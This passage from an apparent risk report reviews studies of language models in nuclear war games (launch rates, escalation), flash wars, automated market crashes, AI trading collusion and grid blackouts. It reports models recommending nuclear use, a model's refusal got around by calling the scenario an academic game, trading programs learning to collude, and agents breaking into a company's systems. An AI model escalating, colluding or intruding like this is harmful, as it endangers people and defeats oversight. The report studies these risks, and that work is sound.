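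Touchent then separated the language of the prompt from the language of the reasoning, using Claude Sonnet in the situation where Alpha was ahead.

| Language of the prompt | Language of the reasoning | Launch rate |
|---|---|---|
| English | English | 93% |
| Japanese | English | 80% |
| English | Japanese | 37% |
| Japanese | Japanese | 7% |

The reasoning language clearly mattered more. The test also suggests that more analysis may not make a model more cautious. Claude launched in 40 per cent of English runs without an instruction to write out its reasoning in English, and in 93 per cent with that instruction.

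Touchent suggests that Japanese texts associate nuclear weapons with victims more than English ones do. That is plausible, but French also reduced Claude Sonnet's launches to zero when Alpha was ahead, so memories of Hiroshima and Nagasaki can't be the whole explanation. Touchent also told the models they were playing an academic game, because several of them, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when he asked directly about a nuclear strike. In practice, some officers might get a refusal instead of a recommendation to launch.

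### Does escalation come from the model or the game?

GPT-5.2 took part in three of these studies, and its behaviour varied enormously.

| Study | Task | How often GPT-5.2 chose nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five responses to a crisis | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne, open-ended games | Compete for territory over as many as 40 turns | 17% of games |
| Payne, deadline games | Hold more territory by a set turn | 100% of games |
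| Touchent, in English | Make the last move against a rival that cannot retaliate | 100% of runs |

Nuclear weapons can be used at many points in a game, so a rate per game should be higher than a rate per answer. But this explains only part of the gap. Even with a 2 per cent chance on every turn, nuclear use would occur in only about 20 per cent of games lasting 11 turns, the average length of games with a deadline. Most of the gap must come from differences in the task, such as what counts as winning, which options are available and whether the other side can retaliate.

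A small experiment at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, supports this explanation. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes AI players in a border dispute between two nuclear powers. The players could make any move and set their own goals, and they found ways to avoid war. They did so again after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson acknowledge that the experiment cannot establish the cause because they ran each version only a few times.

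Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, put more blame on the texts models learn from. Writing on nuclear strategy contains much more about threats and resolve than about accepting defeat or ending a war. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and express their doubts in private. This could explain why models make threats so readily, but not why the same model recommends nuclear use in one experiment and almost never does in another.

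Few studies compare models with people. Lamparth's study suggests that models can be more aggressive than experts, but Jensen and colleagues have no human answers to their scenarios, and Payne had no human players. In the war game with 580 people described earlier, fear for their own command system did not push teams into using nuclear weapons immediately. That game had different rules from Payne's, however, so we can't tell how much of the difference in results comes from AI.

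Games with human players also have distortions. League and Dawson point out that games strongly bias people towards action, and no player is responsible for real deaths. Panda and Reddie conclude that contests between models show how models behave, not how people would conduct a nuclear crisis. They are right, but this is less reassuring if people start to rely on the models.

### Could AI advice calm a crisis?

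An AI adviser could also calm a crisis by suggesting options a tired staff had missed, or by prompting them to check the evidence for an alarming report. It could describe how a planned move would look to the other side, which is easy to neglect under pressure. Panda and Reddie suggest using models in war games to help human players think through an adversary's likely responses.

One of Payne's games shows how such questioning might work. The scenario claimed that the enemy was preparing a massive nuclear strike and that only decisive action could prevent destruction. Claude noted that its intelligence had "significant gaps" and that acting on it could start the war it was trying to prevent. It moved its forces back to their starting positions, and its opponent, Gemini, de-escalated in response, but by the seventh turn Claude was threatening overwhelming retaliation. In the same scenario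 against GPT-5.2, Gemini treated the warning as true and started an all-out nuclear war by the fourth turn.

Small changes to the instructions can make a model more cautious. Elbaum and Panter repeated part of Rivera's experiment with a single small model, Mistral-7B. They added fewer than 50 words asking it to consider ways of reducing tension before it acted. Over ten simulations, the average escalation score fell by 57 per cent and the model took no nuclear actions. Reducing the randomness of the model's answers lowered the score by up to 48 per cent. Giving the model a short summary of research on escalation lowered it by only 8 per cent.

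The experiment did not measure whether the countries achieved their other aims, so some of the calmer advice may have been bad. An adviser that always recommended backing down could encourage an aggressor, and commanders would probably learn to ignore it. Because the advice is sensitive to instructions, an officer who asks how to win may also get a more dangerous answer than one who asks how to avoid a war.

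The evidence that models widen the range of options is weaker. Jensen and colleagues repeated a sample of their questions with "none of the above" added, and the models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation answers. Across all four subjects, however, most of the alternatives the models proposed combined existing options or attached conditions to them, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. A competent human staff would probably think of these too.

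A model can flag a faulty assumption only if it doesn't make the same assumption. In the case of the Chinese ship, a chatbot produced the false claim in the cargo report, and a second model might have flagged it. But models from different companies tend to make some of the same mistakes, and automation bias could lead officers to treat agreement between two models as confirmation. An adviser would be more useful if it directed officers to original evidence they could check themselves.

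The most informative experiment would put teams of experienced officers through the same simulated crisis with and without an AI adviser, and include a false report in some of the games. Jensen and colleagues list research on how people and models work together as one of the next steps. Without such an experiment, the argument that AI advisers would calm a crisis is about as speculative as the argument against it.

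### Flash wars

AI could also be dangerous without advising anyone. In a "flash war", automated forces on both sides respond to each other faster than their commanders can intervene. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes about military technology, discussed the idea in *Army of None* (2018), drawing on the 2010 flash crash in American share prices.

Suppose two rival navies let their defences fire automatically at anything they classify as an attack. A faulty sensor causes one ship to shoot down a harmless drone. The other side's system classifies the shot as an attack and fires at the ship, whose defences fire back and alert the rest of the fleet. If each reply takes ten seconds and commanders need five minutes to understand the situation and order a halt, the systems can exchange 30 replies before the order comes. This can happen even if both systems follow their rules correctly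 after the first mistake, because neither set of rules allows for the other side having fired by accident.

The first step in such an escalation, a local failure by an automated system, has already happened. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence system misidentified a British Tornado jet as an anti-radar missile. The Patriot's crew had about a minute to decide and shot the jet down, killing both men on board. The following month, another Patriot shot down a US Navy fighter and killed its pilot. Both aircraft belonged to the same coalition as the Patriots, so no enemy system fired back.

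Evidence for the rest of the sequence comes mainly from simulations. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (RAND, 2020) describes a war game in which people commanded forces with varying degrees of autonomy, and the speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. A single game shows only that this is conceivable, not that it is likely. Payne's results are less relevant than they might seem because both sides moved simultaneously on each turn, so neither could gain by reacting faster.

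The comparison with financial markets is imperfect. A physical battle should spread more slowly than a wave of computerised sales, because ships and missiles take time to move and forces run out of ammunition. But as Scharre points out, no authority can halt both sides in a war the way a stock exchange can halt trading for everyone. Rivals would have to agree on a pause while their forces were already shooting at each other.

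A flash war also requires both sides to let machines open fire without human approval and to deploy them close enough to react to each other. It would probably remain conventional at first, because most nuclear states insist that a human decide whether to use nuclear weapons. But even a few minutes of fighting could leave hundreds dead and each government convinced that the other had attacked first. Leaders would then expect further strikes, so a false missile warning would be much harder to dismiss.

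## Could an automated market crash become an economic catastrophe?

An automated market crash could become an economic catastrophe if prices stayed low long enough to bankrupt firms that owe money to many others, and if governments then failed to rescue the financial system. No flash crash has come close to this, including the 2010 crash, which inspired the idea of a flash war. It did most of its damage in about 20 minutes, and prices largely recovered the same afternoon. The 2008 financial crisis spread around the world, but it grew out of bad loans and heavy borrowing, not a faulty trading program.

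### The crash of 6 May 2010

The fullest account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (CFTC and SEC, 2010), by staff of the American futures and stock regulators. Investors were already nervous that day about Greek government debt. At 2:32 p.m., an investment company began selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth $4.1 billion, that tracked an index of 500 large American companies. *Flash Crash report released* (2010), a blog post that reproduces the report's summary and a *New York Times* article about it, names the seller as Waddell & Reed.

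The company had sold that many contracts before, but the earlier sale took more than five hours and combined human traders with programs that took account of price. This time it used a single program and finished in 20 minutes. The program was set to sell contracts equal to 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.

That rule created a feedback loop. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell very quickly and hold little for long, bought many of the first contracts and soon resold them, often to each other. This raised the trading volume, and for every extra 1,000 contracts traded, the program aimed to sell another 90. Trading was heavy, but there were few lasting buyers. In one 14-second period, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The value of standing offers to buy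 the contracts fell from nearly $6 billion that morning to $58 million by 2:45. The price fell by more than 5 per cent in four and a half minutes.

The fall spread to shares through arbitrage, as traders bought the cheaper futures and sold the corresponding shares to profit from the price difference. Many firms' trading systems then paused automatically because prices had moved too far, and staff had to check whether the data were wrong. Each pause protected one firm but removed a potential buyer from the market. Some shares traded for a penny and others for $100,000, because the only orders left were placeholders that nobody had expected to be filled. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

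At 2:45:28 a circuit breaker, a rule that halts trading automatically when prices move too far, stopped the futures market for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed, then rose by more than 40 points, or about 4 per cent, in the next three minutes, according to CME Group, which runs the futures exchange. The selling program continued until about 2:51 and sold more than half of its contracts after the halt, as prices recovered. This suggests that the lack of buyers mattered more than the program's sales, and that the pause gave buyers time to return. The halt did not cover shares, and some kept falling, but most had recovered by about 3 p.m.

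The large sale's contribution to the fall is still disputed. It amounted to only 1.3 per cent of the contracts traded that day. In 2015 US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, with manipulating the same futures market by placing large orders that he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty the following year. Neither Sarao nor the investment company could have caused such a fall in a market with plenty of buyers.

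### Errors that stayed local

The case of Knight Capital, an American trading firm, was closer to a pure software failure. On 1 August 2012, new code set off a defective function that Knight had left in its order system. According to the SEC's order against the firm, the system sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders, leaving Knight with unwanted holdings of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and bets against 74 others worth about $3.15 billion. Knight lost more than $460 million. Finextra reports that a group of investors saved it from bankruptcy and that it later merged with a competitor, Getco.

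Knight's purchases and sales were nearly equal, so they probably did little to move the market as a whole. Because Knight was rescued, its shareholders bore most of the loss, rather than the firms it traded with.

In May 2022, a human typing error affected markets in more countries. According to Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but entered an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion, and a trading program began selling the rest. It had sold $1.4 billion of shares across Europe before the trader cancelled the order. Several European share indices fell sharply and recovered within minutes. An AI trader could make the same kind of error, and similar limits on order size would apply to it.

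### How a price fall becomes a financial crisis

A fall in prices does the most damage when the owners of the assets have borrowed heavily. Suppose a fund owns assets worth 100 and owes 90. Its capital is 10, so its leverage, the ratio of assets to capital, is 10. If prices fall by 5 per cent, the fund has assets of 95 but still owes 90, so its capital falls to 5 and its leverage rises to 19. To return to a leverage of 10, it can keep only 50 in assets, so it must sell 45, nine times its loss, and use the money to repay debt.

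A fund with assets A and leverage L that loses a fraction x of its assets must sell (L − 1)xA to restore its leverage.

| Leverage before the fall | Capital left after a 5% fall | Assets the fund must sell |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45 | 5 |
| 5 | 15 | 20 |
| 10 | 5 | 45 |
| 15 | 1.7 | 70 |
| 20 | 0 | Everything |

Lenders enforce such limits through margin calls, which are demands for cash or extra security when the assets behind a loan lose value. A borrower without spare cash has to sell assets. If the sale of 45 lowers prices by another 2 per cent, the fund loses 1 of its remaining 50 and must sell 9 more. Other funds that hold the same assets also lose money and may have to sell.

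Whether the loop grows depends on the funds' leverage, L, and on how easily the market absorbs sales. If selling 1 per cent of the funds' original holdings lowers the price by m per cent, the second price fall is (L − 1)m times the first. This ratio plays the same role as R in the branching model. The second fall is larger than the first if m is above about 0.11 at a leverage of 10, or above 1 at a leverage of 2. Later rounds weaken as the funds shrink, unless more sellers join.

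When buyers disappear, the discount a fund must accept to sell its assets can ruin it. If the fund in the example had to accept 10 per cent below the market price, selling 45 would cost it 4.5 and leave it with capital of 0.5.

Firms also fail when lenders stop renewing short-term loans. Many banks and funds borrow for days or weeks to hold assets that last for years, so a firm can run out of cash even if its assets are worth more than its debts. In September 2008 the Reserve Primary Fund, an American fund that investors used almost like a bank account, lost money on loans to the failed investment bank Lehman Brothers. Investors withdrew about $300 billion from similar funds within a week, and companies that relied on those funds for short-term loans struggled to borrow. An insolvent firm, which owes more than it owns, passes losses to its lenders, who may then lend less to healthy businesses.

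Forced selling through margin calls is usually slower than a flash crash. Lenders base many margin calls on closing prices, and borrowers often have until the next day to pay. A fall that reverses within 20 minutes may therefore cause few forced sales. The 2010 crash happened more than an hour before the stock market closed, but a crash in the last minutes of trading could leave low prices in place overnight and trigger many more margin calls.

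### The 2022 gilt crisis

Forced sales nearly caused a financial crisis in Britain in September 2022. Many British pension funds had invested through liability-driven investment (LDI) funds, which borrow to buy long-term gilts, or British government bonds. A gilt's price falls when its yield rises. Cunliffe (2022), then the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, described what followed in a letter to Parliament.

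On Friday 23 September, the government announced its "growth plan", and long-term gilt yields rose by 0.3 percentage points, then rose further on Monday. LDI managers warned the Bank that worse conditions would force them to sell. Their reports implied sales of at least £50 billion, while average trading in those gilts was only £12 billion a day. By Tuesday evening, several managers expected their funds to owe more than they owned and to begin closing the next morning. Banks that had lent to those funds would then probably have sold the gilts they held as security, pushing prices down further.

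In Cunliffe's example, a fund with a leverage of 2 holds gilts that lose about 30 per cent of their value. By the formula above, the fund must sell gilts worth 30 per cent of its original assets to restore its leverage. Modest borrowing was dangerous because gilt prices fell so far. The yield on 30-year gilts rose by 1.6 percentage points in a few days, while earlier tests had assumed a rise of at most 1 percentage point.

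Higher yields also reduced the present value of the pensions that schemes had promised, so many schemes were not getting poorer overall, and some were better off in the long run. But they couldn't raise cash as quickly as their LDI funds needed it, especially when many small schemes shared one fund. Pinter's *An anatomy of the 2022 gilt market crisis* uses records of individual transactions to show that firms with larger borrowing and derivative positions before the crisis sold more gilts. This is good evidence that debt, rather than a change of opinion about gilts, drove many of the sales.

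On Wednesday morning, the Bank announced that it would buy long-term gilts at whatever scale was necessary, initially up to £5 billion a day. Yields on 30-year gilts fell by more than 1 percentage point that day. In the first six operations, the Bank bought only £3.7 billion of gilts, far less than the £50 billion of sales that managers had warned about. Much of the effect came from the promise to buy, which gave funds time to raise money and less reason to sell at once.

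*Lifting the lid on a liquidity crisis* (2023), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Bank Underground, estimates that LDI investors had sold only about £6 billion of gilts, net of purchases, before the Bank stepped in. The crisis shows that forced sales can disrupt even a large government bond market, but a new economic policy caused the initial shock, not a computer error. An automated trading fault would have to keep prices down for days to have the same effect.

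British regulators have since required LDI funds to keep larger reserves. In March 2026 yields rose sharply again after war broke out with Iran, and the LDI funds coped, according to the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026). Hedge funds, which are lightly regulated investment funds that often borrow heavily, cut their net borrowing against gilts by £19 billion, and the market absorbed the sales. But they still owed £74 billion, and a few funds were making similar bets in several countries, so the same loop could start again among hedge funds.

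### Will AI traders act alike?

In March 2026, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which monitors risks to the British financial system, found little evidence that firms used advanced AI for core trading or lending decisions. Firms considered it too unpredictable and hard to interpret for such work. The committee expected the risk to grow, possibly quickly, as the technology improved.

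Surveys that report widespread use of AI don't contradict this. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that 86 per cent of 196 firms used AI in a survey published in October by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority. Among the 105 firms that completed the full survey, 80 per cent had deployed AI agents, but mostly to support human decisions. Seers (2026) reports another survey in which 52 per cent of finance firms used agents, but in trading, firms mostly gave them lower-risk operational tasks.

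Regulators mainly worry that many AI traders would sell at the same time. Sarah Breeden, Cunliffe's successor at the Bank, warned in June that agents that respond similarly to the same events could make prices more volatile in a crisis. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that by November the committee was examining what happens when agents at different institutions respond to similar information or to each other. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026), Breeden told Parliament that the Bank was working with foreign authorities to simulate such behaviour.

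The International Monetary Fund's *Global Financial Stability Report* of October 2024 found an early sign of faster trading. Exchange-traded funds that used AI replaced their holdings about once a month, while other actively managed share funds typically took more than a year. Frequent trading lets a shared mistake affect prices sooner, though it does not cause crashes by itself.

Laboratory evidence suggests that AI traders copy others less than people do. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), the Federal Reserve economists Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee repeated a classic experiment with language models in place of financial professionals. Each trader received a private clue about an asset's value, saw what earlier traders had done and then chose whether to buy, sell or do nothing. Because the price already reflected the earlier trades, following one's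 own clue was usually the rational choice. The models chose rationally in 61 to 97 per cent of cases, depending on the model, compared with 46 to 51 per cent for the professionals. The models did sometimes follow the crowd when told to maximise profit in versions of the game where following the crowd was profitable.

In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders*, Thomas Henning and colleagues (2025) put language models in a simulated market for an asset whose true value the traders could calculate. Human players often create bubbles and then crashes in this market, but the models mostly traded close to the true value. The models' strategies also varied less than people's.

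That lack of variety could be dangerous outside the laboratory. Traders who ignore one another can still all sell at once if they share the same information and make the same mistake. The traders in Hansen and Lee's experiment received different clues, but models trading in real markets may all read the same false news report and, as the multiple-choice tests suggest, misjudge it in the same way. The experiments give some reason to expect fewer bubbles from AI traders, but they don't rule out simultaneous selling after a misleading signal.

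The instructions firms give their models also matter. In *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (2025), the economist Alejandro Lopez-Lira built a simulated stock market and gave language models different strategies, such as buying undervalued shares or following price trends. The models generally kept to them. A market with varied instructions could therefore remain stable even if every firm used the same model. If most firms gave their models similar instructions, such as selling whenever losses reached a limit, using models from several suppliers would help much less.

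None of these experiments included the debts and margin calls that made the gilt crisis dangerous. A model that trades steadily in a laboratory market may have to sell in a real one because its owner's lenders demand cash. A useful next test would be to give AI traders borrowed money and limits on losses, then send them all the same false report.

### Could AI learn to manipulate markets?

Trading programs may also learn to cooperate at other investors' expense. Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji simulated this in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025). Their programs learned by trial and error, could not communicate and had no instruction to collude. They still learned to trade less aggressively than competitors normally would, which raised their profits. In some markets, each program learned that trading more aggressively would lead the others to do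 the same, reducing its profits. In others, the programs permanently abandoned competitive strategies after a few unlucky losses.

Such collusion makes prices less accurate and trading more expensive, but it seems unlikely to cause a crash directly. It could make the market thinner, so a later error would move prices further. The programs in the study were much simpler than language models, and the simulated market left out many features of a real exchange.

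Deliberate disruption would be more serious. Jonathan Hall, a member of the Financial Policy Committee, argued in his 2024 speech *Monsters in the Deep?* that a trading program rewarded only for profit might learn to make markets unstable because instability is profitable. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that Hall repeated his concerns about collusion and volatility in November. Sarao's case shows that a person with modest resources can manipulate a large market for years, but no AI program is known to have taught itself to cause a crash.

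### Faster runs, shared suppliers and cyberattacks

AI could also speed up bank runs, in which depositors withdraw their money because they fear others will do so first. In September 2008, customers withdrew about $17 billion from the American bank Washington Mutual over roughly ten days. On 9 March 2023, customers withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank, and the bank expected requests for another $100 billion the next morning. Silicon Valley Bank's customers moved this quickly with phones and online accounts, without AI agents.

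Agents that manage companies' cash could react faster still, including to a false rumour. Jon Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann argue in *AI Financial Crises* (2024) that a crisis that once took days or weeks might take minutes or hours. That could leave too little time to intervene. In the gilt crisis, the Bank of England took five days to intervene after the first LDI warnings. Agents could also be less likely than people to withdraw money needlessly if they correctly checked whether deposit insurance covered it. But this would have helped little at Silicon Valley Bank, where more than 90 per cent of deposits were uninsured.

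*AI Agents for Cash Management in Payment Systems* (2025) reports a more encouraging result. Iñaki Aldasoro of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, and Ajit Desai of the Bank of Canada gave a general-purpose language model simulated decisions about which payments a bank should send when cash was short. The model kept a cautious reserve and put urgent payments first, much as a careful human manager would. However, the experiment looked at one bank. If every bank holds back payments until it receives money from the others, their caution can stop the whole system.

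If many firms depend on the same AI supplier, a single fault there could disrupt many of them at once. The Financial Stability Board (2025), which coordinates financial regulation among major economies, examined financial firms' reliance on a few AI providers that would be hard to replace. Regulators still know little about how serious this problem is. Insurance Journal's *AI’s Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up* (2025) reports that the board described their monitoring as at an "early stage". Britain has a legal scheme for supervising suppliers that the financial system depends on, but the government had not placed any company under it by April 2026, according to Breeden's letter.

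Cyberattacks currently worry officials more than AI traders do. Breeden called cyberattacks her "most proximate" concern about AI and financial stability, according to Central Banking's *Agentic AI’s ‘step change’ poses systemic cyber risks*. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the Financial Policy Committee said such incidents had made it more important for firms to prepare for attacks, Sky News Arabia's *بنك إنجلترا* reports.

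An intrusion could make banks unsure who owns what, which no flash crash has done. After the 2010 crash, the exchanges had reliable records of every trade and could cancel those made at absurd prices. If an agent corrupted a major bank's records and its backups, other banks might refuse to trade with it even though its assets had not lost any value. A trading halt would not restore the records. An AI accident of this kind seems more likely to cause a lasting crisis than a selling program, although the agent would have to defeat the backups that banks keep for recovering corrupted records.

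### What circuit breakers and central banks cannot do

A circuit breaker works best when the price fall is a mistake. After 2010, American regulators limited how fast individual share prices could move and lowered the thresholds for halting the whole market. Trading now stops for 15 minutes if the main index falls by 7 per cent, and again at 13 per cent, while a 20 per cent fall ends trading for the day. Trading stopped four times under these rules in March 2020, but shares kept falling until later that month because the spread of COVID-19 gave investors a real reason to sell.

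Trading halts can also cause trouble. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that closed its stock markets for the day after a 7 per cent fall. The markets closed early on two of the first four days, and regulators then suspended the rule. Many investors apparently hurried to sell before a halt could trap them, and AI traders could learn to do the same. On 24 August 2015, American exchanges halted trading in individual shares and funds nearly 1,300 times. Traders then struggled to value funds because some of the shares the funds held were not trading.

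Seers reports that regulators are considering rules or "kill switches" that could stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a crash. Switching off only the AI traders could make the fall worse if they were also the main buyers, as happened on a smaller scale when firms' trading systems paused in 2010. Stopping everyone avoids this, but investors cannot sell during the halt to raise cash for margin calls. Gilts are harder to protect this way because investors mostly trade them through dealers rather than on one exchange.

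Unlike a trading halt, a central bank can provide cash, either by lending to solvent banks or by buying assets, as the Bank of England did in 2022. Its power is greatest in its own currency, because it can create as much as it needs, but doing so can cause inflation. Bank Underground's *Stable gilts and stable prices* (2024) describes a model of the gilt crisis in which the purchases calmed the market with little effect on monetary policy, but only because they were temporary. Longer-lasting purchases would have conflicted with the aim of stable prices. By January 2023, the Bank had sold all the gilts it had bought, according to its *Financial stability buy/sell tools*.

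Central bank lending cannot make an insolvent firm solvent. If borrowers will never repay their loans, someone must take the loss, and the government usually has to decide who. Central banks also need time to find out which firms are in trouble. If a crash bankrupted firms within an hour, officials would probably be too late to prevent the damage and would have to repair it afterward.

### What else would have to fail?

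Even an enormous automated crash need not harm the economy much. On 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell by 22.6 per cent, still its largest one-day percentage fall. Computer programs that sold futures as prices dropped made the crash worse. The Federal Reserve promised to supply cash to the financial system, banks kept lending, and the American economy continued to grow.

Flash crashes have usually reversed because prices were roughly right before the error, so buyers could profit by returning. A crash in an overvalued market might not reverse. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee judged in March 2026 that the share prices of American technology companies focused on AI were particularly stretched, and the Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) described a substantial increase in borrowing in share markets since December 2025. In such a market, an AI error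 could set off a fall that other causes had already made likely. The Financial Stability Board (2026) was especially concerned that a combination of shocks could expose several weaknesses at once.

The 2008 financial crisis gives some idea of the damage such a crash could do. World output fell by roughly 1 per cent in 2009. In *The $100 Billion Question* (2010), Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England estimated that the lost output could eventually be worth $60 trillion to $200 trillion, depending on how much of the loss was permanent. A loss that large meets this report's financial threshold for a global catastrophe, but the crisis fell far short of the thresholds based on deaths. An automated crash that led to a crisis on the same scale would therefore be an economic catastrophe but would not threaten civilisation.

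A much worse outcome would require the systems that limited the damage in 2008 to fail too. One is the payment system, through which firms pay wages and shops pay for food. Economies can survive for weeks or months without normal banking. Irish banks closed for about six months during a strike in 1970, and people kept trading by accepting one another's cheques. In 2015 Greek banks closed for three weeks, and most depositors could withdraw only €60 a day. However, Greek cards still worked for domestic purchases, and Irish shopkeepers often knew their customers. If electronic payments stopped across several large countries and nobody trusted the records, shops could run short of food within days, even if farms and factories were undamaged.

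Public finances are another barrier that could fail. In 2008 the Irish government guaranteed its banks' debts. The bank rescue and the recession raised public debt from about 25 per cent of annual national income in 2007 to well over 100 per cent in 2012, and Ireland needed an international rescue in 2010. Larger countries helped Ireland because they could still borrow cheaply. If investors lost confidence in American, European and Japanese government debt together, no country would be large enough to help them. The Financial Policy Committee has warned that high public debt could already limit how governments respond to the next shock.

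Financial rescues also depend on cooperation between states. In late 2008, the Federal Reserve had more than $500 billion on loan to foreign central banks, which passed the dollars on to their own banks. The Federal Reserve might refuse such loans to a rival during a military standoff. A crash that began with an AI fault could also look like an economic attack, especially if one country's markets fell first. Governments might respond by imposing sanctions or freezing foreign assets.

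In the longer term, a financial crisis can make war more likely by changing who governs. *Going to Extremes* (Funke, Schularick and Trebesch, 2016) covers more than 800 elections in 20 advanced economies. After a financial crisis, the vote share of far-right parties rose by about 30 per cent on average, so a party with 10 per cent of the vote would typically reach about 13 per cent. *Financial Crises and Political Radicalization* (Doerr, Gissler and colleagues, 2022) found that the failure of the large German bank Danatbank in 1931 increased support for the Nazi party most in places that depended on the bank. The Second World War began eight years later and had many other causes. A bank failure can therefore contribute to millions of deaths, but governments have far more chances to change course over several years than traders had in May 2010.

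## Could failures spread across power, communications and computing systems?

Failures have already spread across power, communications and computing systems, because grids need computers and telephone links to run, and those need electricity. In 2003 a blackout that began in Ohio cut power to 50 million people, and in 2024 one faulty software update crashed about 8.5 million computers around the world. AI did not cause either event or the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal. Most people had service back within hours or days. An AI fault would become a global catastrophe only if it caused outages that lasted for months on several continents, which would probably require damage to equipment that is hard to replace.

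### How a blackout spreads

Grids store very little electricity, so power stations must produce almost exactly as much as customers use at every moment. To keep the grid stable, operators watch its frequency and voltage. Frequency, the number of cycles the current completes each second, should be 50 hertz in Europe and 60 in North America. It falls when demand exceeds supply and rises when demand is too low. Voltage, the electrical pressure that drives the current, varies from place to place and must stay within limits everywhere.

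Many blackouts start with an overload. Suppose three parallel lines each carry 70 units of power and can safely carry 100. If one fails, the other two must carry 105 each. Protective relays, which disconnect equipment when its current or voltage looks dangerous, may then shut down both. If they do, the power shifts to other lines, which may also overload.

If enough lines fail, the grid splits into separate sections called islands. In an island with too little generation, the frequency falls, and automatic equipment cuts off some customers to restore the balance, which is called load shedding. If load shedding is too slow or too small, power stations disconnect to protect their turbines and the island goes dark. Disconnecting equipment protects it but puts more strain on the rest of the grid.

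### The 2003 blackout in North America

At 2:14 p.m. on 14 August 2003, the alarm program at the electricity company FirstEnergy stalled, and the company did not notice. The program alerted operators in Ohio when a line failed or a reading passed a safe limit. At 2:41 the server running it failed. The server's work, including the stalled program, moved automatically to a backup, which failed 13 minutes later.

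Computer staff restarted the main server at 3:08 and believed they had fixed the problem, but nobody checked with the control room, and the alarms were still frozen. Operators first told the computer staff about the missing alarms at 3:42. The two groups discussed restarting the whole system, but by then the operators thought the grid was too precarious for them to lose their remaining screens.

Between 3:05 and 3:41, three major power lines shut down after touching overgrown trees. The first was carrying only 44 per cent of its rated load. Each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines, and the third was at 93 per cent of its emergency rating when it failed. Other companies telephoned to report signs of trouble, but FirstEnergy's operators did not connect the reports. One operator dismissed a neighbouring company's report of a line fault as wrong or irrelevant.

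At 4:05 a relay disconnected another major line because its heavy current and low voltage resembled a short circuit. Over about the next seven minutes, the failures spread across parts of eight US states and Ontario. The blackout cost the United States between $4 billion and $10 billion. Some areas waited four days for power, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week.

Investigators estimated that cutting off about 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before 4:05 might have prevented the wider blackout, which interrupted 61,800 megawatts. The operators had time to do this, but without alarms they did not know they needed to.

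In *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability rules for the continent's grids, attributes the blackout to decisions and failures to act by the people and organisations responsible, rather than to the software or the trees. The same reasoning would apply to an AI program that sorted alarms. Such programs will sometimes fail, and the failure is most dangerous if operators take the resulting silence to mean that all is well.

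### The 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal

The blackout of 28 April 2025 spread too fast for anyone to intervene. According to the *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, the cascade began with voltage that was too high, not with overloaded lines.

Power stations can lower the voltage on a grid by absorbing reactive power, which flows back and forth without doing useful work. When a station absorbing reactive power disconnects, the voltage rises. Other stations may then disconnect to protect their equipment, which raises the voltage further.

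At 12:32:57, the grid lost 355 megawatts of generation around Granada. It lost another 727 megawatts in Badajoz 19 seconds later, and 928 megawatts across five provinces one second after that. By 12:33:21, the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had disconnected, leaving Spain and Portugal isolated. Load shedding started in both countries but could not stop the collapse. It was designed for a shortage of supply, and cutting off customers tends to raise voltage further.

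The panel found no single cause. Many solar and wind plants ran in a mode that did not respond to changes in voltage, some conventional stations absorbed less reactive power than the rules required, and some generators disconnected too readily. Spain also had shunt reactors, devices that lower the voltage, but operators switched them by hand. About 58 per cent of their capacity was connected at 12:32, and operators had no time to connect the rest.

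The measures operators had used to damp swings in the grid that morning also contributed, because they raised the voltage, although it stayed within the permitted range. Perrow described this kind of interaction, in which a sensible response to one problem makes another more likely.

*Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (UK Energy Research Centre, 2026) rejects the popular explanation that Spain simply had too much renewable energy. The panel's findings support this, since the problem was how plants controlled voltage. A fast automatic controller could have connected the remaining shunt reactors sooner, but it would not have needed AI. The panel considers the remedies already technically feasible.

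The separation from France helped protect the rest of Europe. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* reports only brief disruption in a small area of south-western France and no significant disturbance elsewhere.

### Why restarting a grid is difficult

Most large power stations need electricity to run their pumps, fans and controls before they can generate any. After a total blackout, operators therefore carry out a "black start", using stations that can start without outside power, such as many hydroelectric plants, to energise nearby lines and other stations. They then reconnect customers in small blocks to keep supply and demand in balance. This process creates several separately powered areas, called islands, which must match in frequency and timing before operators can join them.

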